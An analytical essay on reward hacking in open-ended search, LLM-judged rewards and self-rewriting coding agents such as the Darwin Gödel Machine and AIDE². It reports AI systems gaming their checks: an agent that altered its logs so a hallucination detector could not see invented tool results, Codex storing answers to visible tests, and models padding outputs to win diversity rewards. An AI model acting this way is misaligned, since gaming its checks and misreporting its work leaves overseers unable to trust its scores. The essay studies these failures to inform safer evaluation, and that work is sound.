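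The tasks that GPT-4 itself proposed have a similar gap between description and code. The check for slicing a potato with a knife requires a visible potato, then a visible knife, and then a sliced potato, but it doesn't require the robot to use the knife.

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, use language models to generate entire simulated environments. One model proposes a new task based on similar tasks in an archive, both learned and failed. A second model call turns the proposal into a program that sets up the objects, moves them and calculates rewards. A third compares the result with the most similar archived tasks and rejects it if it isn't interesting. A simulated robot then trains on the task, starting from the skills it learned on a related one. If the robot fails, the system can revise the task, for example by removing obstacles.

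The program also includes a separate success check. Faldor and colleagues argue that this check is less open to reward hacking than the reward, because the robot doesn't learn from it. This is reasonable for a single robot's training, but the check also decides which tasks enter the archive as learned, and later robots start with the skills of robots that passed. A mistaken check can therefore still influence the search. The model writes the reward and the check together, from the same description, so one misunderstanding can affect both.

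The printed code for a task called Construction Site Cleanup shows how this can happen. According to the description, the robot must pick up bricks, metal and planks one piece at a time and put each in the correct bin. In the code, a piece counts as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it then touches the correct bin. The bins are solid boxes that nothing can go inside, and the code doesn't enforce the limit of one piece at a time. A robot could pass the task by pushing every piece against the correct box and returning to its start.

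No robot exploited this code, because the task comes from a run without training in which the researchers assumed that every task would be solved. The meaning of "place" changed in a single step, when the model turned the description into a program, so this is not gradual semantic drift. An archive could build on that change if later tasks started from robots that had only learned to push.

In the runs with training, Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether robots had completed their tasks, and the success check matched their judgments 72.7% of the time. How good this is depends on how often the participants judged a task complete, since a check that always reported success would match them that often. Either way, a 27.3% disagreement rate is high enough to matter in a system that keeps building on its earlier results.

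Faldor and colleagues also added a condition to ANNECS, so that a task counts only if a language model rates it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC scored higher on this measure than versions without the archive or the requests for interesting tasks. But the measure favors OMNI-EPIC, which also uses a language model to select tasks. OMNI-EPIC also led on their other measure, how widely the tasks spread out in a map of text similarity, which doesn't depend on a model's judgment of interest. This supports the claim that it produces more varied tasks, though variety is easier to measure than interest.

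### Does a language model escape Goodhart's law?

Zhang and colleagues argue for OMNI by pointing to the failures of hand-written measures. They cite Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A search that rewards novelty may produce many superficially different solutions, and one that rewards a formula for curiosity may settle on a narrow kind of exploration. People can recognize an interesting task without being able to define one, so they propose using a model that has learned this ability.

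The argument explains why a language model may be a better proxy than a short formula. It doesn't show that the model can't be exploited, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They expect any model to develop "pathologies" once a system optimizes against it, for example when a task generator is trained to produce whatever the model rates as interesting.

OMNI-EPIC applies only light pressure of this kind. Its judge accepts or rejects each task the generator writes, but the generator's weights don't change. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues illustrate, the judge rejected one of 23 tasks.

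In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) optimized harder against a language model's judgments by using the model as the judge in MAP-Elites. In one experiment, they evolved short stories about a spy and a politician over 2,000 iterations. The program showed a language model a few existing stories and had it write another. The program then asked a judging model whether the new story was good and on topic, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the quality score. Similar questions about whether the story was romance or horror, and whether its ending was happy or tragic, determined its cell in the grid.

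As with the fooled image classifier, a model both classified each candidate and rated its quality, but this time the results held up better. Human readers' ratings of a selection of the winning texts agreed reasonably well with the model's. By both sets of ratings, the method produced a better and more varied collection than the simpler methods.

One likely reason is that a language model wrote the candidates. Random changes to an image can produce something very unlike a photograph, but a language model asked for another story will usually write something that reads like a story. Most candidates therefore resembled the texts the judge had learned from. The search was also shorter than the ones that fooled AlexNet.

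The study also gives some reasons for caution. Bradley and colleagues found that equal steps in the model's score didn't correspond to equal changes in the text, so they adjusted the cell boundaries to match what human readers noticed. They also report that some other pre-trained models were more prone to reward hacking when used for scoring. Agreement with people therefore depended on which model did the scoring and on a human check of its scale. Romance, horror and happy endings are also among the most familiar categories for a language model.

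### Judging unfamiliar work

A judge faces a harder test when a search leaves familiar categories behind, and recent studies give only indirect evidence on whether it would still agree with people there. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) reports high agreement between people and GPT-4o, a model that handles both images and text, on whether images are interesting. But when asked directly, both called almost every image interesting. If two judges each say yes to 95% of images at random, they will agree on about 90% of them without sharing any taste. High agreement of this kind does little to show which of two images a search should keep.

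*A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares people's ratings of mathematics problems with those of language models. The models captured some of what people found interesting but generally missed how much people differ from one another. People's ratings of interest and difficulty were not highly correlated, but for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the correlation was 0.9 or higher. A search that used such a model to find interesting problems might mostly find hard ones. It could exploit this weakness because it is easy to make a problem harder without making it more interesting, for instance by using larger numbers.

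In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested judges against mathematicians' choices. He used Mathlib, a large library of theorems with machine-checked proofs, and recorded which theorems its contributors marked as main results, which appeared on curated lists, and which had names. He then compared a language model's ratings with a simple weighted sum of measurable features, such as the length of the proof and the range of subfields it draws on.

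For main results, the weighted sum ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one in about 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The language model scored about 76% from the statement alone, and combining the two gave 81%. When the model could also read the proofs, it matched the weighted sum on main results and named theorems and beat it on curated lists. Gangloff attributes the model's lead on curated lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks.

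A newly invented theorem is not yet part of the canon, so this advantage should disappear when an open-ended search would need it. The rest of the model's ability might carry over to new theorems, since Gangloff found no sign that the model relied on remembering particular papers. His judges were models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

His results also weaken the claim that only a language model can capture human interest, because a formula did nearly as well. But the formula's weights were fitted to human choices, and it predicted choices among theorems that people had written for other reasons. It favors proofs that are long relative to their statements, so a program rewarded by it could pad its proofs with unnecessary steps. This padding would not be detectable from the formula's accuracy on Mathlib. The same caution applies to the language model, because predicting what people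 value in existing work is easier than judging work produced to earn a high rating.

Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the judge with new human ratings as often as necessary, and some later methods for training language models also revise their rewards during training. New ratings could correct a judge that had begun to accept padded proofs, if the raters could recognize the padding. They would help less with work that people don't yet understand.

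*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects to using human interest as the standard. An artificial learner differs from a person in structure and knowledge, so what a person would want to learn next may not help it most. On this view, an autonomous system should be able to find promising areas that human intuition hasn't explored, and regular human ratings could steer it away from them. This is a drawback of OMNI's approach for someone who wants the most capable learner, but a designer who needs to understand what the system produces has reason to accept it.

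## Rewarding language models for diverse answers

OMNI uses a language model to judge what is interesting because simple formulas for novelty and curiosity are easy to exploit. One well-known exploit is the noisy TV problem, which Yuri Burda and colleagues discussed in a 2018 study of agents rewarded for observations they fail to predict. This reward encourages an agent to explore a maze, because corridors it has learned to predict stop giving reward. But if the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can get more reward by staying in front of the screen. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best guess is always ½, with a squared error of ¼, so the reward never runs out.

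An archive of earlier screens would not help, just as an archive did not help with the twisting robots in the maze. Rewarding learning progress would help, because the agent never gets better at predicting static.

A language model that earns reward for varied answers doesn't have to find a television, because it can write random text itself.

### Measuring the diversity of answers

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but often narrows what the model writes. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained this way to recommend a city 100 times. It chose Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. This narrow range is a drawback for someone who wants alternatives, or who samples many solutions to a problem hoping that one is right.

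Their method, DQO, also rewards a group of answers for being unlike each other. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of length 1, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The embedding does the job of the behavior descriptor in novelty search. DQO then puts the similarity of every pair of answers into a matrix L and takes its determinant, which is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two answers with similarity s,

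det(L) = 1 − s².

This is 0 if the answers are identical, 0.36 if their similarity is 0.8, and 1 if they are unrelated.

DQO uses the logarithm of this number, which falls without limit as two answers become identical and so makes training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix I, which increases each diagonal entry by 1. For two answers the determinant becomes 4 − s², and its logarithm ranges only from 1.10 for copies to 1.39 for unrelated answers. For a group of answers y₁ to yₖ to a prompt x, the model then tries to maximize

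[r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, yₖ)] + α × log det(L + I) − β × (departure from the starting model).

Here r is the quality reward, α sets the weight of diversity, and the last term discourages the model from changing too much. During training, each answer is rewarded for the diversity it adds to the group. In a group of two, a copy adds log(3/2), or 0.41, and an unrelated answer adds log(4/2), or 0.69.

With DQO, the model recommended 11 different cities in 100 attempts, most often Budapest (45 times). When the model was instead rewarded for the average distance between answers, it recommended only four cities, and 85 of its 100 answers were New Orleans or Asheville. Chen and colleagues explain that a few widely separated clusters of answers can have a high average distance, whereas the determinant DQO uses falls when answers within a cluster are nearly the same.

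### Correct answers with irrelevant text

Chen and colleagues also trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the quality reward checked only the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. In the paper's example, it works out that a girl has 110 coins, then adds an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

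Under the formula, adding unrelated endings to correct solutions can raise the reward. Two correct solutions with a similarity of 0.9 have a diversity term of 1.16. If unrelated endings lower the similarity to 0.2, the term rises to 1.38. Both solutions still get full marks on the answer check because they still contain the correct number.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that off-topic text would earn less. The model then added text that was superficially on topic. For example, it correctly calculated that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours, and then invented a problem about how long Bobby must walk his dog.

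Both are cases of reward hacking, and both arose because a model can easily vary whatever the quality check does not cover. The first check covered only the final answer, so the model could add anything after it without penalty. The corrected check also covered the topic, but not whether the extra text served any purpose. Chen and colleagues print one example of each exploit without saying how often it occurred, so the examples show that a model can learn these exploits, but not how readily it does so.

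The padding did not appear when a reward model, a separate network trained to rate answers, scored the whole response. With this reward, DQO solved 76.3% of the problems in one attempt, about the same as training for quality alone (76.8%). Given ten attempts, DQO solved 91.2%, compared with 87.9% for quality-only training. The ten-attempt result is better evidence of useful variety than the scores for varied wording, because padding would raise those scores without making any solution correct.

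The two rewards still conflict even with a reward model. When Chen and colleagues added only a tenth of the identity matrix and set α to 2, one-attempt accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. In a group of two, adding a tenth of the matrix instead of all of it makes the gap between copies and unrelated answers about six times as large, which greatly increases the pressure for diversity. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that needing a reward model limits DQO, since developers commonly train reasoning models by checking only the final answer.

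### Paying for diversity only above a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which withholds the diversity reward from poor answers. The model answers each prompt six times, under instructions such as "You are role 1", and learns to make the six answers differ. Leaving out the role instruction gives a single ordinary answer. MoDA's reward for each answer is

quality reward + 100 × gate × distance to the nearest other answer − penalties.

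The gate is 1 if a reward model's score for the answer reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold for a prompt, the researchers score five answers from the starting model and compute

threshold = lowest score + a × (highest score − average score),

where a is a constant. Suppose the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a is ½. The threshold is then 3.5. An answer that scores 3 earns nothing for being different, while one that scores 4 earns the full diversity reward, even though it is worse than the starting model's average of 5. With these numbers, the gate excludes bad answers but doesn't demand good ones. The quality reward still favors better answers, but it levels off for scores far above the threshold.

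The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role labels. Switching languages is another easy way to make answers differ, and without a penalty for it, quality fell in some cases. For one model, GLM-4-9B, the researchers had to raise this penalty's weight from 0.1 to either 100, according to their description, or 10, according to their table of settings.

In 100 requests for a shade of blue, the trained version of another model, Qwen3-8B, named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. On a set of open-ended prompts, the average distance between its answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%.

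The researchers also trained versions with simpler rewards:

| Reward during training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × diversity | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
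| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

MoDA's distance here is well below the 0.482 in the main results, perhaps because the researchers trained the models in this comparison for half as long. The table supports the claim that a plain sum of quality and diversity is fragile, since raising the weight from 1 to 10 ruined the answers under roles. It is weaker evidence for the gate, because the researchers describe the simpler rewards only as weighted sums, and MoDA's penalties may explain part of the difference.

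Without a role instruction, the model with a weight of 10 scored 64.5%, slightly better than the starting model. Anyone who tested only ordinary answers would have missed the damage.

MoDA's evaluation has a similar gap. The open-ended prompts have no quality score, so the researchers used accuracy on the seven standard tests instead, which doesn't measure whether the varied answers to the open-ended prompts were any good. Where the varied answers did get a quality score, the results were mixed. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA raised the distance between the model's answers on NoveltyBench, a creative benchmark, from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

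In the printed samples, some of the variety seems to come from storytelling around the recipes. Asked for a cocktail made with rum, the starting model suggested piña coladas and margaritas, and the margarita recipes mostly used tequila. The trained model improved on this by naming six different rum drinks, but one answer was narrated by an archivist in an invented world called Oasis Prime, and another included a legend about a ghost ship. The embedding model takes the whole answer as input, so these additions can count as diversity along with the recipe. Whether this is reward hacking depends on whether the designer wanted more drinks or more ways of presenting one.

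The reward model also tended to favor long answers, and GLM-4-9B learned to open with phrases such as "As a model". Removing these openings raised its NoveltyBench score from 2.74 to 3.30, but the starting model had scored 4.14, so the openings explain only about 40% of the loss. Using a judge that scores the whole answer prevents the padding exploit seen in GSM8K, but a model can still exploit the judge's own preferences.

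### Revising the reward during training

A designer could keep revising a reward as a model finds new ways to exploit it. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) automate these revisions for creative writing and roleplay, which they call open-ended because there is no known solution to check answers against. Instead of rewarding diversity, their method addresses the related problem that a reward may suit a model's early answers but not its later ones.

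EvoRS represents the reward as a network of small scoring steps. Each step has criteria and a scoring method, and further rules combine the results. The method matters as much as the criteria. Li and colleagues collected 20 responses with faults such as invented authorities and scored them in several ways. The average score out of 1 was 0.958 with a checklist, 0.709 with a continuous quality score, and 0.423 with a method that deducts points for flaws. Adding another item to the checklist might not have been enough to correct its high scores.

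Every five training steps, a designer model, GPT-5.4, reads recent responses and the scores used to compute their rewards. It diagnoses a fault in the reward and proposes several revisions. EvoRS scores the same recent responses with the current reward and each revision, then adopts the revision that best corrects the fault without changing scores that were already sound. If no revision is better, it keeps the current reward.

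Li and colleagues compared EvoRS with fixed lists of criteria, called rubrics, and with methods that change only the criteria. Three other language models judged the quality of the final responses. The hacking rate measures how often responses contained patterns that the researchers had defined as reward hacking before the comparison.

| Training | Writing quality | Writing hacking rate | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hacking rate |
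|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric (RLAIF) | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt (RaR) | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Rubric with added criteria (RLER) | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Rubric from comparing responses (OpenRS) | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

EvoRS was the only method that reduced hacking below the starting model's rate. Its lead over the next best method was less than half a point in writing quality but much larger in roleplay.

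During training, the main check that a revised reward still matches its designers' intent is the comparison on recent responses. This comparison tests whether the revision corrects the fault that GPT-5.4 diagnosed, so it offers little protection if the diagnosis was wrong. For example, if GPT-5.4 misclassified an unusual style as a flaw, a revision that reliably penalized that style could pass.

The audit for hacking is more independent because the designer model, GPT-5.4, never saw its categories, so a fall in the hacking rate reflects more than the model's approval of its own work. But the audit can detect only the kinds of hacking listed in advance, and it measures the outcome without determining which revisions EvoRS adopts. The graders, judges and auditors are all language models and may share blind spots.

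The final reward seems to suit a particular stage of training rather than to define quality in general. When Li and colleagues used it from the start of a new run, roleplay quality reached only 60.6, slightly below the starting model's 60.9, compared with 65.7 when the reward changed during training. A designer therefore can't tell what the model learned to value from the last version alone, because earlier versions shaped those values too.

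Comparing each revision of the reward with the previous version can also miss slow semantic drift. EvoRS can revise the reward up to 24 times in a run of 120 steps, and each change could look reasonable next to the last one. Scoring a fixed set of old responses with every new version would help detect this drift, but not in kinds of writing that appeared only later.

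## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

EvoRS has one language model revise the reward that trains another, whereas a coding agent can revise its own program. The agent is a language model plus the surrounding code, called the scaffold or harness, which gives the model tools, selects its input and controls when it stops. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate methods that update the model from methods that update the scaffold, which are usually faster and easier to reverse. The systems in this section leave the model unchanged and rewrite the code or instructions around it.

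Self-rewriting programs are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could modify and test. But it depended heavily on its user. Ren and colleagues recount that the user had to interpret the results and remove rules that had drifted into uselessness. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, needs no such user because it rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for a coding agent. Whether a new search tool helps, for example, depends on how the model uses it. Later systems therefore test each rewrite, which makes the test score a proxy for improvement.

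### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with scores on coding benchmarks. (Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, two of the researchers, had also worked on OMNI.) Their system, the DGM, starts with a single agent that has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. It then repeats five steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The program picks an agent from the archive, favoring high scores and few children.
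2. *Diagnose.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. *Rewrite.* The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code.
4. *Test.* The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. *Admit.* The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

In the first step, each agent gets a weight

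w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to be chosen. The program thus concentrates on strong agents but never rules out a weak one.

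Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus", but it counts earlier attempts and doesn't measure whether an agent differs from the others. The DGM has no behavior descriptor, and two agents with nearly identical code can both enter the archive. The archive comes from open-ended search, and admission works like a minimal criterion, but the benchmark score still acts as a fixed objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the tasks along with the agents as a step toward "true open-ended processes". The agents can't edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

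### The contribution of the archive

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. OpenAI has since called SWE-bench Verified unfit as a measure of coding ability.

The Polyglot figures come from a final test on the full benchmark. During the run, the researchers used only 50 tasks, on which the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, but the winning agent scored more than seven points lower on the full benchmark. Its higher score during the run was probably due partly to luck and partly to overfitting to those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench figure may be inflated in the same way, since it comes from at most 200 of the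 benchmark's 500 tasks, including those used to select agents.

The researchers also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed or changed. The scores below come from the smaller sets of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always rewrites the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always rewrites the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

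The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak baseline. It keeps the latest agent that can still edit code, even when that agent is worse than its parent, so one bad rewrite hampers every later one. A version that always rewrites the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full DGM beats it by eight to ten points. The ancestors of the DGM's best SWE-bench agent included two that scored below their own parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that rewrote only the best agent would have skipped both.

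Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so an eight-point lead is unlikely to be luck if the other version varies as little. There is less evidence from SWE-bench because runs there are expensive. A DGM run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the last two versions in the table cost $10,000 each, so some of DGM's lead over them may come from the extra spending.

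Most of the accepted changes were sensible engineering. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. They also began trying a task several times and using a model to choose the best attempt.

Such changes should help on other tasks too, and some did. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the starting agent, although the run that produced it never used Polyglot. When the researchers replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model. The best Polyglot agent was tested with two Claude models, and with each its rewrites added little more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the second barely supports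 this.

The transfer between benchmarks matters because o1's proposals could have passed SWE-bench answers on to the DGM's agents. The material o1 read for its diagnosis included the benchmark's private tests, which the agents never saw while solving tasks. The prompt asked for improvements that would work on any project, and the researchers found no memorized answers in the logs and code changes they inspected. Memorized SWE-bench answers also wouldn't have helped on Polyglot.

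### An agent that removed the evidence

The clearest reward hacking occurred in a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for agents that would stop inventing tool results. When the history of its work grows very long, the model sometimes reports the result of a tool it never ran, for example that all tests passed when it had run none.

To detect invented results, the researchers checked the model's own text for markers that an agent's code adds to its records whenever it runs a tool. If the text contained these markers, the model was imitating a tool. Agents earned up to one point for avoiding this and up to a second point for using tools in every call to the model. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. A later agent, only two rewrites away from the starting agent, scored a perfect 2.0. It had changed its record-keeping so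 that the check could no longer find the evidence it needed, and the model could still invent results.

The falling towers that Sims evolved and the pictures that fooled AlexNet exploited measurements they could not change. This agent changed part of the measurement, because the code it was allowed to rewrite also produced the records. The meaning of a high score changed in a single step, as the meaning of "place" did in OMNI-EPIC's cleanup task, and later agents could have inherited the change.

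The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers. They report that hacking was more frequent when the code was visible, but give no rates. Hiding the code could not prevent this hack, because the check still depended on records that the agent controlled. As with Ofria's digital organisms, the agent doesn't need to understand the check, because a rewrite that disables it by accident scores just as well.

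The archive made this failure easier to undo. It still held the agent that scored 1.67, so the researchers could return to that agent after inspecting the winner. A search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded it. But an archive also preserves agents that cheat. The DGM doesn't use agents with perfect scores as parents, so if the researchers rescaled the two-point score to run from 0 to 1, the cheating agent would have had no offspring, but an agent that cheated and scored 1.9 would have been among the most likely to be chosen as parents.

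### Visible tests and real gains

Besides hiding the checking code, evaluators can let an agent improve its work on visible tests and then evaluate the result on different, hidden ones. Weco AI, which develops AI research agents, has used this method to measure how often gains on the visible tests are real. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly edited code to raise a score.

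Some of the agents worked on KernelBench, where the task is to speed up kernels, small programs that perform one operation on a graphics chip. The visible score measured the kernel's speed on its own, while the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained with that kernel in place. In 73.8% of the optimizations, the kernel became faster on its own but the training did not. The gap between visible and real success widened from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, which asks for heuristics for tasks such as scheduling and packing, 46.8% of the optimizations raised the score on a few visible cases without raising it on the full set.

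These figures count every proxy gain without a real gain as reward hacking. That fits the definition, but it means the 73.8% isn't the share of agents that used a trick. One agent might write a kernel that works only for the input sizes in the test. Another might legitimately double the speed of an operation that takes up 2% of the training time. This would cut training time by only 1%, which normal variation between measurements could hide.

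Zhao and colleagues also tried having agents review their own work for hacking. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the hacking rate on KernelBench fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. It didn't fall with a 10% or 20% chance, and there is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would work. Reviewing every improvement reduced the rate to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviews don't change the score, so an agent trying to raise its score still has the same reason to exploit it.

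Their newer benchmark, SpecBench, contains 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification requires. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. At one point it produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it selected on the visible score, whereas selecting on the hidden score would have kept the compiler.

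Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that passed their own tests but didn't work together. Showing agents some tests that combined features helped on some tasks but not on others. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database but rose by 25 points for the compiler. Better visible tests therefore can't reliably replace hidden ones.

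### AIDE² and its hidden grades

Weco applied the separation to self-improvement in September 2026. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model, and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² grades the rewritten agent on private data:

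g(a) = (1/T) × (sum of the private scores of the solutions that agent a submits on T tasks).

Suppose one version of the agent submits a solution with a public score of 0.9 and a private score of 0.6, and another submits one with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The second version gets the better grade, even though its public score is lower. Every version has the same dollar budget for each task, so an agent can't gain an advantage by spending more.

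Unlike the DGM, AIDE² has no archive of possible parents. Each rewrite starts from the agent with the best grade so far, although the outer agent can read earlier versions and their grades. The research agent never sees the private data, but the agent that writes the rewrites sees the private grades.

The outer agent in the main run was a production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. It stayed the same throughout, so this run shows one agent improving another of similar design, whereas in the DGM each parent rewrites its own code. The researchers also tested whether an improved agent could take over the outer loop. Over three runs each, it averaged a grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent, and they call the result inconclusive.

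In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven beat the best grade so far, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. One further run accepted two rewrites and another accepted four.

The private grades can also mislead because they vary by chance, so picking the highest of about a hundred tends to pick a lucky one. Later rewrites then build on that lucky one. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that played no part in selection. They also measured reward hacking on KernelBench tasks, a kind of task the agents had not seen during the run.

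| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench | Reward hacking on kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% | 55% |
| Best agent by rewrite 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% | 39% |
| Best agent by rewrite 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% | 39% |

The four benchmarks cover programming contests, machine-learning competitions, weather forecasting and research code, and higher scores are better on all of them. The improvements over the starting agent are good evidence that the rewrites did more than fit the tasks used for selection. The final agent clearly beats the human-built one on ALE-Bench, but its lead on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error.

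### Interpreting the fall in reward hacking

For the kernel test, Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as hacked if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but, in training, crashed or lost over half of that speedup. Weco's earlier study used a different criterion, so the 55% and the 73.8% are not comparable.

The test used 38 combinations of a kernel and a model. The rates correspond to about 21 hacked combinations for the starting agent, 12 for the final agent and 15 for the human-built one. The difference between the final agent and the human-built one is about three combinations, which is too small to mean much. The drop from 21 to 12 is more substantial, but all the improved agents in the test come from a single lineage, so it is unclear whether another run would produce the same drop.

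A lower rate could also mean that an agent finds fewer speedups. If it fails to make a kernel faster on its own, that kernel can't count as hacked. The share of apparent speedups that turned out to be hacked would better measure the agent's tendency to hack.

The researchers don't identify which rewrites caused the fall. Whenever the final agent prompts the model for code, it includes a reminder that hidden data will determine the score and an instruction to prefer solutions that generalize. This added text is one plausible cause. Adding only this text to the starting agent and repeating the kernel test would show how much of the fall it explains. If it explains most of the fall, a person could have obtained the same benefit by writing a sentence. The final agent also has a rule that penalizes unusually high scores, but the rule never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers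 replayed it on the outside tests.

Another rewrite complicates the claim that the evaluation stayed separate from the agent, because it could affect the private scoring. One task's private scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. The repair seems sensible, but it can also raise an agent's score without improving its solutions, so it may account for some of the rise to 0.778 and some of the lead over the human-built agent on the selection tasks. Selecting agents by score favors this patch, which made the score more accurate, but it also favors cheating like that of the DGM's agent, which affected its own check and made the score meaningless.

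The developer of AIDE² ran all of these tests and also built the human-made agent used for comparison. That agent is a strong baseline, ranking among the best on FML-Bench, but independent researchers would need to repeat the kernel test before the fall in hacking could be considered established.

### Archives and hidden evaluation

The archive and the hidden evaluation in these two studies address different problems, and a system could use both. An archive helps with deception because it preserves stepping stones. Hidden evaluation helps with reward hacking because an agent that fits only the visible tests gains no advantage in selection.

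The results also differ less clearly than the designs. The DGM experiment that produced the cheating agent already hid its checking code. AIDE² keeps only the best agent, but the research agent it developed searches more widely than the one it started with. The starting agent almost always refined its highest-scoring solution. The final agent maintains five different strategies and favors those that have done well or been tried only a few times. Every five steps, it also reworks its best solution under a different strategy. Its search therefore protects variety, much as the DGM's parent rule does.

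The two studies also measured different things. The DGM paper describes a hack in one experiment but gives no hacking rate for its main runs, while the AIDE² study gives rates for one lineage. They used different models, tasks, budgets and procedures for writing the changes. AIDE² had no comparison run that selected on public scores, so the fall in hacking could have come from hidden grades or from any process that makes a research agent more careful.

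A direct test would compare four systems that differ only in whether they keep an archive and whether they select on hidden scores. Researchers would run each system several times and count the hacked solutions on unfamiliar tasks. At the DGM's price of $22,000 per run, five runs of each system would cost $440,000. This helps explain why the question is still open and the evidence is limited to two studies of a few runs each.

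The best available evidence for archives is the DGM's comparison with always rewriting the best agent. The fake compiler is a clear case in which selecting by hidden tests would have given a better result. Neither example shows how archives and hidden tests work together. An archive might weaken hidden evaluation, for example, by preserving many cheating agents that a keep-the-best search would drop. It might also make hidden evaluation more effective by preserving honest agents that were wrongly ranked second because of noise in the hidden grades.

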